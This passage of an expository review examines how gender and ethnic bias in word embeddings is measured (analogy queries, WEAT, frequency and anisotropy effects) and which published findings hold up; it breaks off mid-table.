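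A pitcher plays softball, but a receptionist has no more to do with softball than with football. To estimate how much of such a similarity comes from gender, the group removed each word's component along the gender direction, rescaled what was left to length 1 and measured the similarity again. If w and v are the original vectors and w′ and v′ the altered ones, the share due to gender is

β(w, v) = (w · v − w′ · v′) / (w · v)

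Suppose two words have a similarity of 0.30 and lean female by 0.3 and 0.4. The gender direction contributes 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the similarity. Removing it leaves 0.18, which rescaling raises to about 0.206. β is therefore (0.30 − 0.206)/0.30, or 31 percent.

For "softball" and "receptionist" the share (β) was 67 percent, for "waitress" 35 percent, for "registered nurse" 29 percent and for "pitcher" about zero. The paper concludes that gender largely explains why such words lie near "softball", but "receptionist" is the only one of its examples above half. The calculation also assumes that a single direction contains all the gender information in the embedding. If some lies elsewhere, β is too low. Still, the example illustrates that a program can pick up gender from words that merely correlate with it, even if it never sees "she" or "he".

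### The answer that the code rules out

Standard programs for solving analogies never return any of the three input words. In "man is to doctor as woman is to X", X cannot be "doctor", whatever the corpus contains. *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2020) bases its main objection on this rule. The rule suits the questions that Mikolov's group wrote to test embeddings, since the right answer is always a word not in the question. But for a question about occupations, "doctor" is arguably the unbiased answer.

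The title analogy shows what the rule does. The program gives every candidate word d the score

score(d) = cos(d, computer programmer) − cos(d, man) + cos(d, woman)

and returns the word with the highest score. "Computer programmer" has a similarity of 1 with itself. "Homemaker" has a similarity of 0.50 with it, according to Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*. Now suppose, with invented figures, that "homemaker" is 0.15 closer to "woman" than to "man", and "computer programmer" 0.10 closer to "man". The scores are

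- computer programmer: 1 − 0.10 = 0.90
- homemaker: 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65

Without the rule, the top answer is "computer programmer" by a wide margin. The rule makes the program skip that phrase, so "homemaker" can rank first with a score of 0.65.

Nissim and colleagues changed the code so that it could return input words, and ran three well-known queries on the Google News vectors:

| Query | With the rule | Without the rule |
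|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to | homemaker | computer programmer |

Even with the rule, the query with "man" and "woman" returns "gynecologist"; "nurse" appears only when the query uses "he" and "she". The answer "gynecologist" may have little to do with who practises medicine. A 2019 preprint of the same article notes that several of the top answers are professions whose patients are women, and that replacing "woman" with "dog" gives "veterinarian".

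The right-hand column does not show that the embedding is fair. On the standard test questions, lifting the rule cut accuracy from 71 to 21 percent, mostly because the program now gave answers such as "man is to king as woman is to king." That answer does not show that "king" has no gender in the embedding.

The cosines reported by Zhang and colleagues show how hard it is for another word to outscore the input word. "Man" and "woman" have a similarity of 0.77, so the arrow between them has a length of √(2 − 2 × 0.77), or 0.68. The arrow from "computer programmer" to "homemaker" has a length of 1. For "homemaker" to overcome its deficit of 0.50, the cosine between the two arrows would have to exceed 0.50/0.68, or 0.74. The arrows for the ten gender pairs that Bolukbasi's group chose have an average cosine of only 0.5 with one another. So for two words as far apart as these, even an arrow as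 gendered as the one from "father" to "mother" would usually have too low a cosine. The program will nearly always repeat the man's job unless a rule excludes the input words and forces it to name a different word for the woman, so neither result shows whether the embedding associates the job with men.

Bolukbasi's group listed this problem as a weakness of the standard method in an appendix to their 2016 paper, and their own formula for generating pairs works differently. But as Nissim and colleagues noticed, the analogy in the paper's title came from the standard method. The group's formula could not have produced it, because they kept only the 50,000 most frequent entries and "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th.

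The generator's answers also depend on its vocabulary size and distance limit. In the preprint, Nissim and colleagues used its formula to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to". At the original distance limit of 1, the answer was "nurse" with the 25,000 most frequent words, "midwife" with 50,000 and "gynecologist" with 100,000. With a limit of 0.8 and 50,000 words, it was "doctors".

The published analogies also depend on which queries researchers choose to run and which answers they choose to print. Nissim and colleagues re-examined a 2019 paper by Manzini and others whose title began "Black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini's group had accidentally run the query backwards and had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected the error in later versions, but Nissim's group found that some of the words reported there ranked far below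 the top answer. "Warzone", given as the answer to an analogy about Muslims, ranked 7,172nd on average.

### How much work does the arrow do?

Before the dispute about bias, Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, questioned whether the analogy test measures relations at all. He tested word2vec embeddings built from web pages and Wikipedia on questions such as "debug is to debugging as scream is to X". When the question's own terms were allowed as answers, the answer was the third term ("scream" in this example) in 93 percent of cases and the second term ("debugging") in another 5 percent.

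Linzen then restored the exclusion rule, ignored the first pair and took the nearest neighbour of the starting word. For plurals this solved 70 percent of the questions, because the nearest neighbour of a singular noun is often its plural. Reversing the arrow still solved 45 percent. Plurals were an extreme case. Across all categories, in the embedding with a window of five words on each side, the full method solved 60 percent of the questions, 36 percentage points more than the nearest neighbour alone. The arrow usually helps, but you can't tell how much from a single correct answer.

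Zhang and colleagues applied this reasoning to gender. "Man" and "woman" are each other's nearest neighbours, so subtracting one and adding the other moves the third word only a little, and the answer tends to be one of that word's close neighbours. For example, the program completed "man is to apple as woman is to what?" with "apples". They also tested 550 pairs of words unrelated to gender, such as singulars and plurals or countries and capitals, by putting one word of each pair into the same question. The program returned the other word 22 percent of the time overall and 76 percent of the time for plurals.

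From this they concluded that "homemaker" appears in the title analogy because it resembles "computer programmer", possibly through noise, and not because of gender bias. The conclusion goes further than the evidence. A similarity of 0.50 explains why "homemaker" was a candidate. But unless it was the nearest neighbour of "computer programmer", adding the vector from "man" to "woman" must have moved it ahead of closer words. One could check by looking up that nearest neighbour and by running the query with "man" and "woman" exchanged. If "homemaker" came up only in the original query, gender would have played a part in selecting it.

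Zhang and colleagues also dismissed the pair generator because its distance limit makes it return similar words. But the limit only determines which pairs are eligible. The generator then ranks those pairs by how closely they align with "she" and "he", and about half of the top 150 were pairs such as aunt/uncle that differ in gender by definition. A method that ignored gender would be unlikely to produce such a list. The stereotyped pairs on it therefore reflect something about gender in the embedding, although their number depends on the limit, the vocabulary and the raters.

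Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated the flaws of the test from the properties of the vectors. If countries lie in one region of an embedding and capitals in another, the arrow from France to Beijing will be roughly parallel to the arrow from China to Paris, even though both pairings are wrong. They found that the arrows for true pairs were more nearly parallel than those for shuffled pairs, so the regularities in the embedding are real, but the standard test measures them badly.

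The exact pairing in an analogy hardly matters for occupational bias. If "nurse" and "interior designer" lie towards "she", and "surgeon" and "architect" towards "he", the bias would be the same if "nurse" were paired with "architect" instead of "surgeon". We can measure where each occupation lies between "she" and "he" without using an analogy.

### Occupations without analogies

Measuring an occupation's position between "she" and "he" does not involve searching for the nearest word, so the exclusion rule does not affect it. The score can also be zero, whereas an analogy query always returns a word, even if that word scores barely higher than the next one. The objection to the analogies therefore does not undermine the ranking of occupations or its correlation of 0.51 with people's stereotypes. Nissim and colleagues maintain that embeddings contain human biases and reject only the use of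 analogies to detect them.

The ranking of professions also depends on which gender pair is used. When Zhang and colleagues scored 320 professions with each of the ten gender pairs, only about a quarter leaned the same way every time. By one common measure, "surgeon" leaned male with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". If each result were a coin flip, all ten pairs would agree for about one profession in 500, so the pairs clearly share some information. They are also related words, which makes agreement easier. Still, a claim about any one profession needs support from more than one pair. The evidence is much better for the broad pattern across occupations than for where "surgeon" falls.

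A single analogy can illustrate a bias that researchers have established by other means, but it cannot establish the bias or measure its strength. It also cannot show whether the embedding exaggerates the bias in the corpus, because the query uses only the embedding. A long list of generated pairs is better evidence if the researchers publish the whole list and the settings that produced it.

### Reassessments since 2025

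The old analogies are still used. *Exploring Large Language Models (LLMs) through interactive Python activities* (2025), a teaching paper, has students complete "man is to surgeon as woman is to" and treats the answer "nurse", instead of "surgeon", as a sign of stereotypes in the training text. If its function follows the standard code, it could not have returned "surgeon". *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of the language model BERT, cites the title analogy as a demonstration that word2vec captures gender stereotypes, though it also reports the objection that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions.

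Other recent work still uses the measurement but not the analogies. *Guilt by Association* (2026) checks the gender labels of 124 stereotyped concepts by comparing each concept's average similarity to five female words, such as "she" and "woman", with its average similarity to five male words. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) applies the 2016 recipe for the gender direction to four open language models, using all but one (Mary/John) of the ten original pairs. In three of the models, a first name's position along this one direction predicted the name's usual gender about as well as the full vector did, or better. The positions predicted less reliably whether a model would make biased guesses about people's occupations.

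In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado (2025) draws on queer studies to object to measuring bias on a single axis between male and female. She argues that such a score treats the two as symmetrical opposites and merges different problems, such as stereotyping, insult and the absence of a group from the text. Even if an occupation's position between "she" and "he" is accurate, it may not show which of these problems, if any, caused it.

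## How is the bias measured, and how far can the measures be trusted?

The most widely used measure of bias in embeddings, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), compares lists of words instead of placing single occupations between "she" and "he", so the oddities of any one word matter less. Its results reproduce many well-known human biases. But its scores also depend on things other than bias, including how common the words are, and some of its best-known results are weaker than they first appeared.

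### The Word Embedding Association Test

WEAT is modeled on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a psychological experiment that measures how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. Most people are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed. Psychologists take the faster pairing as a sign that people link the two ideas. An embedding has no reaction times, so WEAT uses cosine similarity instead.

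The test needs two equally long lists of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, such as career words and family words. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size compares the two target lists:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

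Suppose, with invented figures, that "John" has cosines of 0.30 with "salary" and 0.26 with "office", which average 0.28, and of 0.12 with "wedding" and 0.24 with "home", which average 0.18. His score is 0.10. Here are six names scored in this way:

| John | Paul | Mike | Sarah | Lisa | Amy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 |

The male names average 0.06 and the female names −0.04, a gap of 0.10. The standard deviation of all six scores is 0.065, so the effect size is 0.10/0.065, or 1.54.

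A permutation test then checks whether chance could easily produce such a gap. It divides the six names into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways. Only one division, which swaps "Mike" and "Sarah", gives a larger gap than the real one, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

The effect size measures how cleanly the two lists separate, regardless of how strong the associations are. If every score in the table were a hundredth as large, the effect size would still be 1.54, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. The effect size reaches its maximum of 2 when all the words within each list have the same score. A low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but any systematic difference between the two lists of names could have produced the gap.

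### Flowers, names and careers

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced WEAT and applied it to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from published psychological studies, which kept them from picking words that would give the result they expected. All eight IAT findings they tested came out in the same direction as in people:

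| Target words | Attribute words | People (IAT) | GloVe (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| flowers / insects | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| musical instruments / weapons | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European-American / African-American names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| male / female names | career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| math / arts | male / female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
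| science / arts | male / female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| mental / physical disease | temporary / permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| young / old people's names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

They also tested names from a hiring experiment in which economists answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European-American names were 50 percent more likely to get an interview. In GloVe, these names were also closer to pleasant words than the African-American names were, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant words.

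Caliskan and colleagues point out that the numbers for people and for GloVe are not on the same scale, because the IAT tests people and WEAT tests words. The 1.81 for names and careers therefore does not mean that GloVe links men with careers more strongly than people do. The first version of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), likens a WEAT result to an average over everyone who wrote the corpus, with no way to observe how the writers differ.

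For the third test in the table, Caliskan's group had to drop 18 of the 50 African-American names from the original IAT because they were too rare in the corpus. To keep the lists the same length, they also dropped 18 European-American names at random. Later research on word frequency makes this detail more important than it seemed in 2017.

The group also calculated a normalised version of s for each of 50 occupations, using female and male words as attributes, and compared it with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States in 2015. The correlation was 0.90. For first names used by both men and women, the correlation with the percentage of women among people with the name was 0.84.

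Other researchers have found a weaker relationship between occupations and gender. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) reports a correlation of 0.57 for 62 British occupations, using GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire text. In the Google News vectors, the correlation for American occupations is about 0.71. So the 0.90 is at the top of a range that depends on the embedding, the gender words and the occupations chosen.

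### A century of American text

The Google News figure comes from *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018), which used embeddings as historical evidence. The researchers separately averaged the vectors of female words such as "she" and male words such as "he", then scored each occupation by how much closer it was to one average than to the other. They did this for nine embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, which other researchers had trained on books and other historical texts.

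In every decade, occupations with a larger share of women tended to be closer to the female words. The relationship was sometimes weak, with women's share of the jobs accounting for as little as 12 percent of the variation in the scores in some decades. The average score leaned male throughout but moved steadily towards zero between the 1950s and the 1990s, as the share of women in these occupations rose. A given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in every decade, which makes comparisons over time more credible.

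Even occupations with equal numbers of men and women leaned male in the embeddings in each decade. For present-day vectors, Garg's group tested whether stereotypes explain what job statistics do not, using occupation ratings that Bolukbasi's group had collected from crowd workers. The ratings accounted for 66 percent of the variation in the Google News scores, and women's share of the jobs accounted for 45 percent. When their 2017 preprint combined both in a single regression, the ratings still predicted the scores, but the job shares had no detectable predictive power. The embedding therefore matches people's beliefs about occupations more closely than the share of women in them.

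Embeddings are harder to check against past attitudes than against data on jobs, because few surveys go back far enough. People's ratings of 230 adjectives in 1977 and 1990 accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the embeddings of those decades. The gender associations of adjectives changed more between the 1960s and the 1970s than between any other consecutive decades, which fits the timing of the women's movement.

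The group studied ethnic stereotypes using lists of 20 surnames. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames in 1910 included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel", and in 1990 they included "passive", "complacent" and "sensitive". But the scores for Asian surnames across occupations correlated only weakly with census figures, with an r² of 0.065. The study excludes Black Americans because their common surnames overlap too much with those of white Americans.

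### Comparing countries

In *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, Napp (2023) applied WEAT to embeddings of text from Wikipedia in 82 languages and from the web archive Common Crawl in 75. She translated the IAT word lists and matched each language to the country that contributes most to its Wikipedia. The stereotypes linking men with careers, math and science were stronger in richer and more individualistic countries. The combined score correlated at 0.54 with national income and 0.67 with an index of individualism. In the career test, the English corpus scored 0.042 and the Bengali corpus −0.003, which is close to neutral.

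Napp found stronger stereotypes in richer countries, even though women there have more equal access to education and work. She relates this result to earlier findings that men and women in such countries differ more in their choice of occupation and in personality traits.

Her own data give a reason for caution, because a country's score depends heavily on which texts represent it. The combined scores from Wikipedia and Common Crawl had a correlation of 0.59, so either source accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. For science and arts alone, the correlation was 0.42.

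*A World Full of Stereotypes?*, a study of several European languages, notes that grammatical gender also complicates WEAT. In French, for instance, "science" is feminine and "art" is masculine, so the articles and adjectives around them differ for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. This could push a French score in the opposite direction from the stereotype.

In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues compared 99 countries and 51 regions of the United States. They trained a separate embedding on English-language tweets from each place and measured how far themed lists of words leaned towards women. They posted the paper as a preprint in January 2026, but its tweets and international gender-gap figures date from 2018, so its results describe that year.

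Where words about government leaned more female, women tended to have more political power (r² = 0.28). The strongest result across American regions was that women earned less relative to men where words about threats, such as "dangerous" and "toxic", leaned female (r² = 0.51). None of four randomly chosen word lists, a useful check that many studies omit, had an r² above 0.09.

Still, the American comparison involved 45 combinations of word lists and statistics, and the largest of 45 results will usually overstate the true relationship. For each result, the program also used a fifth of the places to select the most predictive words from a list, then included those places in the final calculation, which inflates the fit somewhat. English tweets from a country where few people tweet in English may also be a poor guide to its culture.

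### "Door" against "curtain"

All these studies assume that a score of zero means no bias. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that this assumption can fail. Even if a word has the same association with two attribute words in the corpus, and the embedding reproduces the corpus statistics perfectly, WEAT gives a score of zero only if the two attribute words are equally common.

Word frequency can distort bias scores based on cosine similarity, because a word's frequency affects the length of its vector and cosine similarity divides by length. Suppose "door" has a vector of length 2 and a dot product of 3 with each of two attribute words, whose vectors have lengths of 5 and 4. The cosines are 3/(2 × 5) = 0.30 and 3/(2 × 4) = 0.375. "Door" therefore seems more closely associated with the word whose vector is shorter, even though the dot products, which reflect the association in the corpus, are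 equal.

Ethayarajh's group thought that this often goes unnoticed with gender because most gendered words have a counterpart of similar frequency. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) gives word counts from the 2021 English Wikipedia that only partly support that assumption. "Girl" and "boy" are about equally common, but "man" occurs nearly twice as often as "woman", and "he" occurs 11.8 million times against 3.5 million for "she".

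The second proof concerns lists that contain only one word each. The standard deviation of two scores is half the distance between them, so dividing the distance by it always gives 2 or −2, however small the distance is. By choosing the attribute words, one can then get almost any result:

| Target words | Attribute words | Difference in scores | Effect size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door / curtain | masculine / feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | "door" is more male |
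| door / curtain | woman / man | 0.071 | 2.0 | "door" is more female |
| dog / cat | womanly / manly | 0.001 | 2.0 | "dog" is more female |

The permutation test gives a p-value of zero in all three rows, but this is hardly evidence of anything. Two words can be divided between two lists in only two ways, and the p-value counts only divisions that score higher than the real one. A p-value of zero therefore means that the one other division doesn't score higher.

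This second proof is less of a problem for the original tests, whose target lists had 6 to 32 words each. With eight names on each side, for example, there are 12,870 ways to split the names between the two lists. But the proof does show that a large effect size can accompany a negligible association, so researchers should always report the raw difference too.

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. The argument about frequency supports a weaker claim, since a difference in vector length could also cancel a real association. Their own measure, the relational inner product association (RIPA), is the dot product of a word's vector with a gender direction, without dividing by the length of the word's vector.

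### Common words lean male

To test the effect of frequency directly, Valentini's group measured the gender lean of 222,144 words in SGNS and GloVe embeddings of Wikipedia. Common words leaned male in both. This could have reflected how Wikipedia uses those words, so the group put all 1.7 billion words of the corpus in random order. Each word kept its frequency but had random neighbours, so no word had any real association with men or women.

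Common words still leaned male in the shuffled text. The effect was large for the nearly 12,000 words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. Rare words leaned female in GloVe and slightly male in SGNS. Since the shuffled text contained no stereotypes, the lean must come from the measure. The researchers' explanation is that embeddings encode frequency as well as meaning, and the male words in the test are mostly more common than the female ones. The same effect might explain part of the male lean that Garg and colleagues found in occupations with equal numbers of men and women.

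Valentini and colleagues prefer a measure that skips the embedding and uses co-occurrence counts:

bias(x) = log [ P(x | female words) / P(x | male words) ]

For "she" and "he" alone, this measure is the gap between two PMI scores, which was log 9 for "nurse" in the earlier invented corpus. On the shuffled text, it leaned slightly male at all frequencies, with no clear dependence on frequency. But it is noisy for rare words and misses second-order associations.

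Word frequency can also create a false result about race. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on a sample from all the areas, then made a version for each area by training the model further on 500,000 of its tweets. They ran the WEAT for names and pleasantness on every version.

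Areas with higher anti-Black scores also showed more anti-Black bias on the IAT, with a correlation of 0.23, and adjusting for poverty, education, population and region hardly changed the relationship. But when the researchers then adjusted for how often Black names appeared in each area's tweets relative to white names, the coefficient fell to 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. The relationships with four other measures of racial attitudes and segregation also lost statistical significance.

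Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. Rare names therefore end up closer to unpleasant words, even if nobody writes anything unpleasant about the people who have them. Black names are rare on Twitter in places where few Black people live, so the score is higher there.

Van Loon and colleagues call the detected bias "a complete methodological artifact". A statistically insignificant coefficient does not prove that no relationship remains, and the coefficient for explicit bias was still 0.10. But other results support their explanation. Areas where people expressed more racial resentment in surveys had lower anti-Black scores, when a measure of prejudice should give them higher ones.

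### When all vectors point the same way

The number of dimensions in an embedding can also distort cosines. In *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) examined the average lean along the gender direction, which Bolukbasi's group had reported as 0.08 for 327 occupations. Mirzaev's group trained embeddings of different sizes on the same Wikipedia articles and found that the average shrank towards zero as the number of dimensions grew. The similarity of randomly chosen words shrank too, so the decline probably reflects how cosines behave in many dimensions rather than a fairer embedding. Changing the number of dimensions often altered the average more than changing the corpus did. The ranking of the occupations was more stable, at least with 128 or more dimensions.

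A bias figure such as 0.08 therefore means little unless the embeddings being compared have the same size and training settings. Even then, the result depends on which words are used to measure bias. The measured difference in bias between two Reddit forums, one about politics and one about pictures, was no larger than what resampling the word lists could produce.

In some models, nearly all the vectors point in a similar direction, a property called anisotropy, which distorts cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, because they share a large first entry. Subtracting that entry leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. WEAT subtracts one average cosine from another, which cancels the distortion only if it affects all the words in the test equally.

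Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, correct for this with a method known as whitening. They estimate the average vector μ and the table of variances and covariances Σ from a large sample of vectors. Each vector x then becomes

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

The subtraction removes what all the vectors have in common. The multiplication shrinks directions in which the vectors vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little, so that the variation is about equal in every direction.

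The researchers ran the ten tests of Caliskan and colleagues on seven models, before and after whitening. Two were static embeddings, word2vec and a smaller version of GloVe than the one Caliskan and colleagues used in 2017. The other five produce contextual embeddings, which they averaged over up to 20 sentences for each word. Random pairs of vectors had an average cosine of 0.06 in word2vec, 0.19 in GloVe and 0.997 in GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

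Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance after whitening and 10 gained it. Before whitening, GPT-2 seemed to associate pleasantness more with weapons than with musical instruments (d = −0.87), but afterwards it showed the expected association with instruments (d = 1.05). So anisotropy can hide or reverse an association as well as inflate one.

To test whether the correction improved the results or only changed them, Ono's group also compared cosines with human ratings of word similarity. On one standard set, whitening raised the correlation with the ratings from 0.26 to 0.62 for GPT-2 and from 0.48 to 0.59 for GloVe. For word2vec, the correlation fell slightly on that set, from 0.69 to 0.66, and rose slightly on a second set. The correction is well supported for GPT-2 and GloVe, but these comparisons give little reason to prefer the whitened results for word2vec.

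### Which findings survive?

The link between occupations and gender has the best support, because it appears with several embeddings, measures and sets of job statistics. Rekabsaz and West also found it with direct co-occurrence counts, which do not involve the geometry of an embedding. The exact strength of the correlation is less certain.

After whitening, flowers and musical instruments are still significantly associated with pleasantness in both static embeddings, though in word2vec the effect size for instruments versus weapons falls from 1.63 to 1.03. These tests involve no social group, but they show that WEAT can detect a real association.

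Whitening barely changes the link between male names and careers, with the effect size going from 1.89 to 1.81 in word2vec and from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe. The link is more sensitive to the choice of names. Sutton and colleagues reproduced it with the original eight male and eight female names and longer lists of work and family words. When they replaced the names with a much larger set from a baby-name website, only minor differences remained. Rare or unisex names could dilute a real association, but the large effect in the original test may not extend to names in general. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticizes bias studies more generally for tending to use short word lists and often including no neutral words for comparison.

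The evidence on math, science and the arts is mixed. Sutton's group used longer lists of gendered words and confirmed the stereotype in GloVe, but in word2vec both tests lost significance after whitening. Whitening did not clearly improve word2vec's cosines, so the loss of significance casts only limited doubt on the finding.

The tests of racial names and pleasantness account for 8 of the 12 results that lost significance. The test with the longest list of names lost significance in both GloVe and word2vec, and its effect in GloVe fell from 0.95 to 0.24. The two tests with names from the hiring experiment gave smaller effects in both embeddings but remained significant.

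Ono and colleagues do not know why the race tests changed most. Word frequency may be one reason. Valentini's group cites earlier research showing that the directions in which word vectors vary most partly encode frequency, and whitening shrinks those directions. If frequency is a reason, part of the original racial effect came from the rarity of African-American names, as it did in the tweets van Loon studied. Repeating the test with African-American and European-American names of equal frequency would show how much of the effect remains.

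## Why can no single document show the bias?

An embedding can link architecture with men even if its corpus contains no sexist sentence. Each article about an architect may simply use "he" or "she" to match that person's gender. The link comes from how many articles are about male architects and how many are about female ones, which nobody can learn from reading a single article.

### How much would one have to read?

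Suppose a corpus uses "he" and "she" equally often. When "architect" appears near one of them, the pronoun is "he" 55 percent of the time and "she" 45 percent. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, give a way to tell such a skew from chance. They measure it as the gap between two PMI scores, which for equally common pronouns is the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts. Its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance produces, is about

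SE ≈ √(1/count with "he" + 1/count with "she")

In 400 mentions, we would expect about 220 with "he" and 180 with "she". The skew is log(220/180), or 0.20, with a standard error of 0.10. That puts it two standard errors from zero, which is roughly the usual threshold for ruling out chance. With only 100 mentions, the expected skew is still 0.20, but the standard error is also 0.20, so the result could easily be due to chance.

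A single article has far fewer mentions. If "architect" appears near a pronoun five times in an article, and each pronoun is an independent draw, "she" will outnumber "he" in about 41 percent of such articles, so a reader who judged the corpus by one of these five-mention articles would get the direction of the skew wrong that often.

A reader learns even less from real articles, because the pronouns in them are not independent of one another. A profile of one architect uses the same pronoun throughout, so thirty mentions in it count as roughly one observation. The reader would therefore need a sample closer to 400 architects than to 400 mentions.

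Strong stereotypes can be detected in less text. In the 2014 English Wikipedia, Valentini and colleagues found "nurse" about 3.7 times as likely to appear near female words as near male ones. If male and female words were equally common, 14 independent mentions would be enough to show a skew that large, with 11 near female words and 3 near male ones. A reader might notice it after a dozen or so articles about different nurses, but not after one.

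### Adding up the tables

GloVe trains on one table of co-occurrence counts for the whole corpus. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, point out that this table is a sum. If X(k) is the table of counts for document k, and the corpus has n documents, then

X = X(1) + X(2) + … + X(n)

Here is an invented corpus of 100 articles, each about one architect and each with four pronouns near the word "architect":

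| | near "he" | near "she" |
|---|---|---|
| each of the 55 articles about a man | 4 | 0 |
| each of the 45 articles about a woman | 0 | 4 |
| whole corpus | 220 | 180 |

Every article is accurate but completely one-sided. The 55 to 45 split appears only in the bottom row, the row the program uses. After the counts are added, the table doesn't record which article each one came from. Word2vec reads the text window by window instead of building a table, but Levy and Goldberg's result means that the same totals determine its best possible vectors.

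On Wikipedia, Valentini and colleagues found that these totals correlated with women's share of occupations about as strongly (0.69) as SGNS and GloVe embeddings did (both 0.71). Most of the occupations also had a skew too large to attribute to chance.

### "Male nurse" and the blue pencil

Searching for explicit statements about gender can make the bias look reversed, because people tend to mention what is unusual. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" was fifteen times as frequent as "was on time". Phrases for plane crashes were more than twice as frequent as phrases for motorcycle crashes, although the United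 States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

Gordon and Van Durme trace this partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People rarely say that a pencil is yellow or that a man has two legs, because listeners already assume it, but they do mention that a pencil is blue or that a man has one leg.

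The same habit affects how people write about gender. According to *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" is many times more frequent than "male quarterback". Anyone who counted only these phrases would conclude that most nurses are men and most quarterbacks are women.

Such phrases are too rare to determine the overall association. Suppose a corpus has 40 uses of "male nurse" and 10 of "female nurse", but "nurse" appears another 750 times near "she" or "her" and 200 times near "he" or "his". The combined counts lean female by 760 to 240, even though the explicit phrases lean male by 40 to 10.

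Bolukbasi's group noted that the vector for "nurse" is nevertheless closer to the female words, and attributed this to the neighbours that words share (second-order association). Shared neighbours may contribute, but the Wikipedia counts suggest that they aren't necessary. Valentini and colleagues counted direct co-occurrences within a window of ten words. Their list of male words included "male" itself, so every "male nurse" counted towards the male side, and "nurse" still leaned female by 3.7 to 1. Counting only the phrases in which a writer chose to specify gender produces the misleading result.

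A human reader can infer more from "male nurse" than a counting program can. Gordon and Van Durme observe that "Molly handed me a blue pencil" implies that pencils are not always blue. Similarly, a writer who specifies "male nurse" probably expects readers to assume that a nurse is a woman unless told otherwise. A reader can therefore infer from one sentence what its writer takes for granted, but not how common that assumption is in the rest of the corpus.

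Reporting bias also makes the totals a poor guide to the world. If newspapers write about famous architects, and most famous architects are men, the corpus will lean male whatever the makeup of the profession as a whole. More text of the same kind won't correct this. However, language models can partly overcome some forms of the problem. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested models on the typical colours of objects, which people seldom state. Large models of that time, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, followed human judgements more closely than smaller ones.

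### Deleting every sentence with the pair

If an embedding learned the relation between "king" and "queen" from sentences that contain both words, deleting those sentences should destroy that relation. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) tried this in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, using about 106 million sentences from web pages. They tested the embeddings with the standard family questions, which use 46 words such as "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". They deleted all 450,875 sentences that contained both words of any male–female pair in the set, then trained word2vec on the rest.

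Accuracy on the family questions fell only from 91.1 to 85.0 percent. In a harsher version, they deleted every sentence that contained any two of the 46 words, whether or not the two formed a pair. This removed 2,830,852 sentences, or almost 3 percent of the corpus, and accuracy fell to 69.8 percent. They also used a second set of male–female questions from another benchmark, and repeated the deletions on Wikipedia:

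| Questions | Corpus | Nothing deleted | Pairs deleted | Any two words of the set deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
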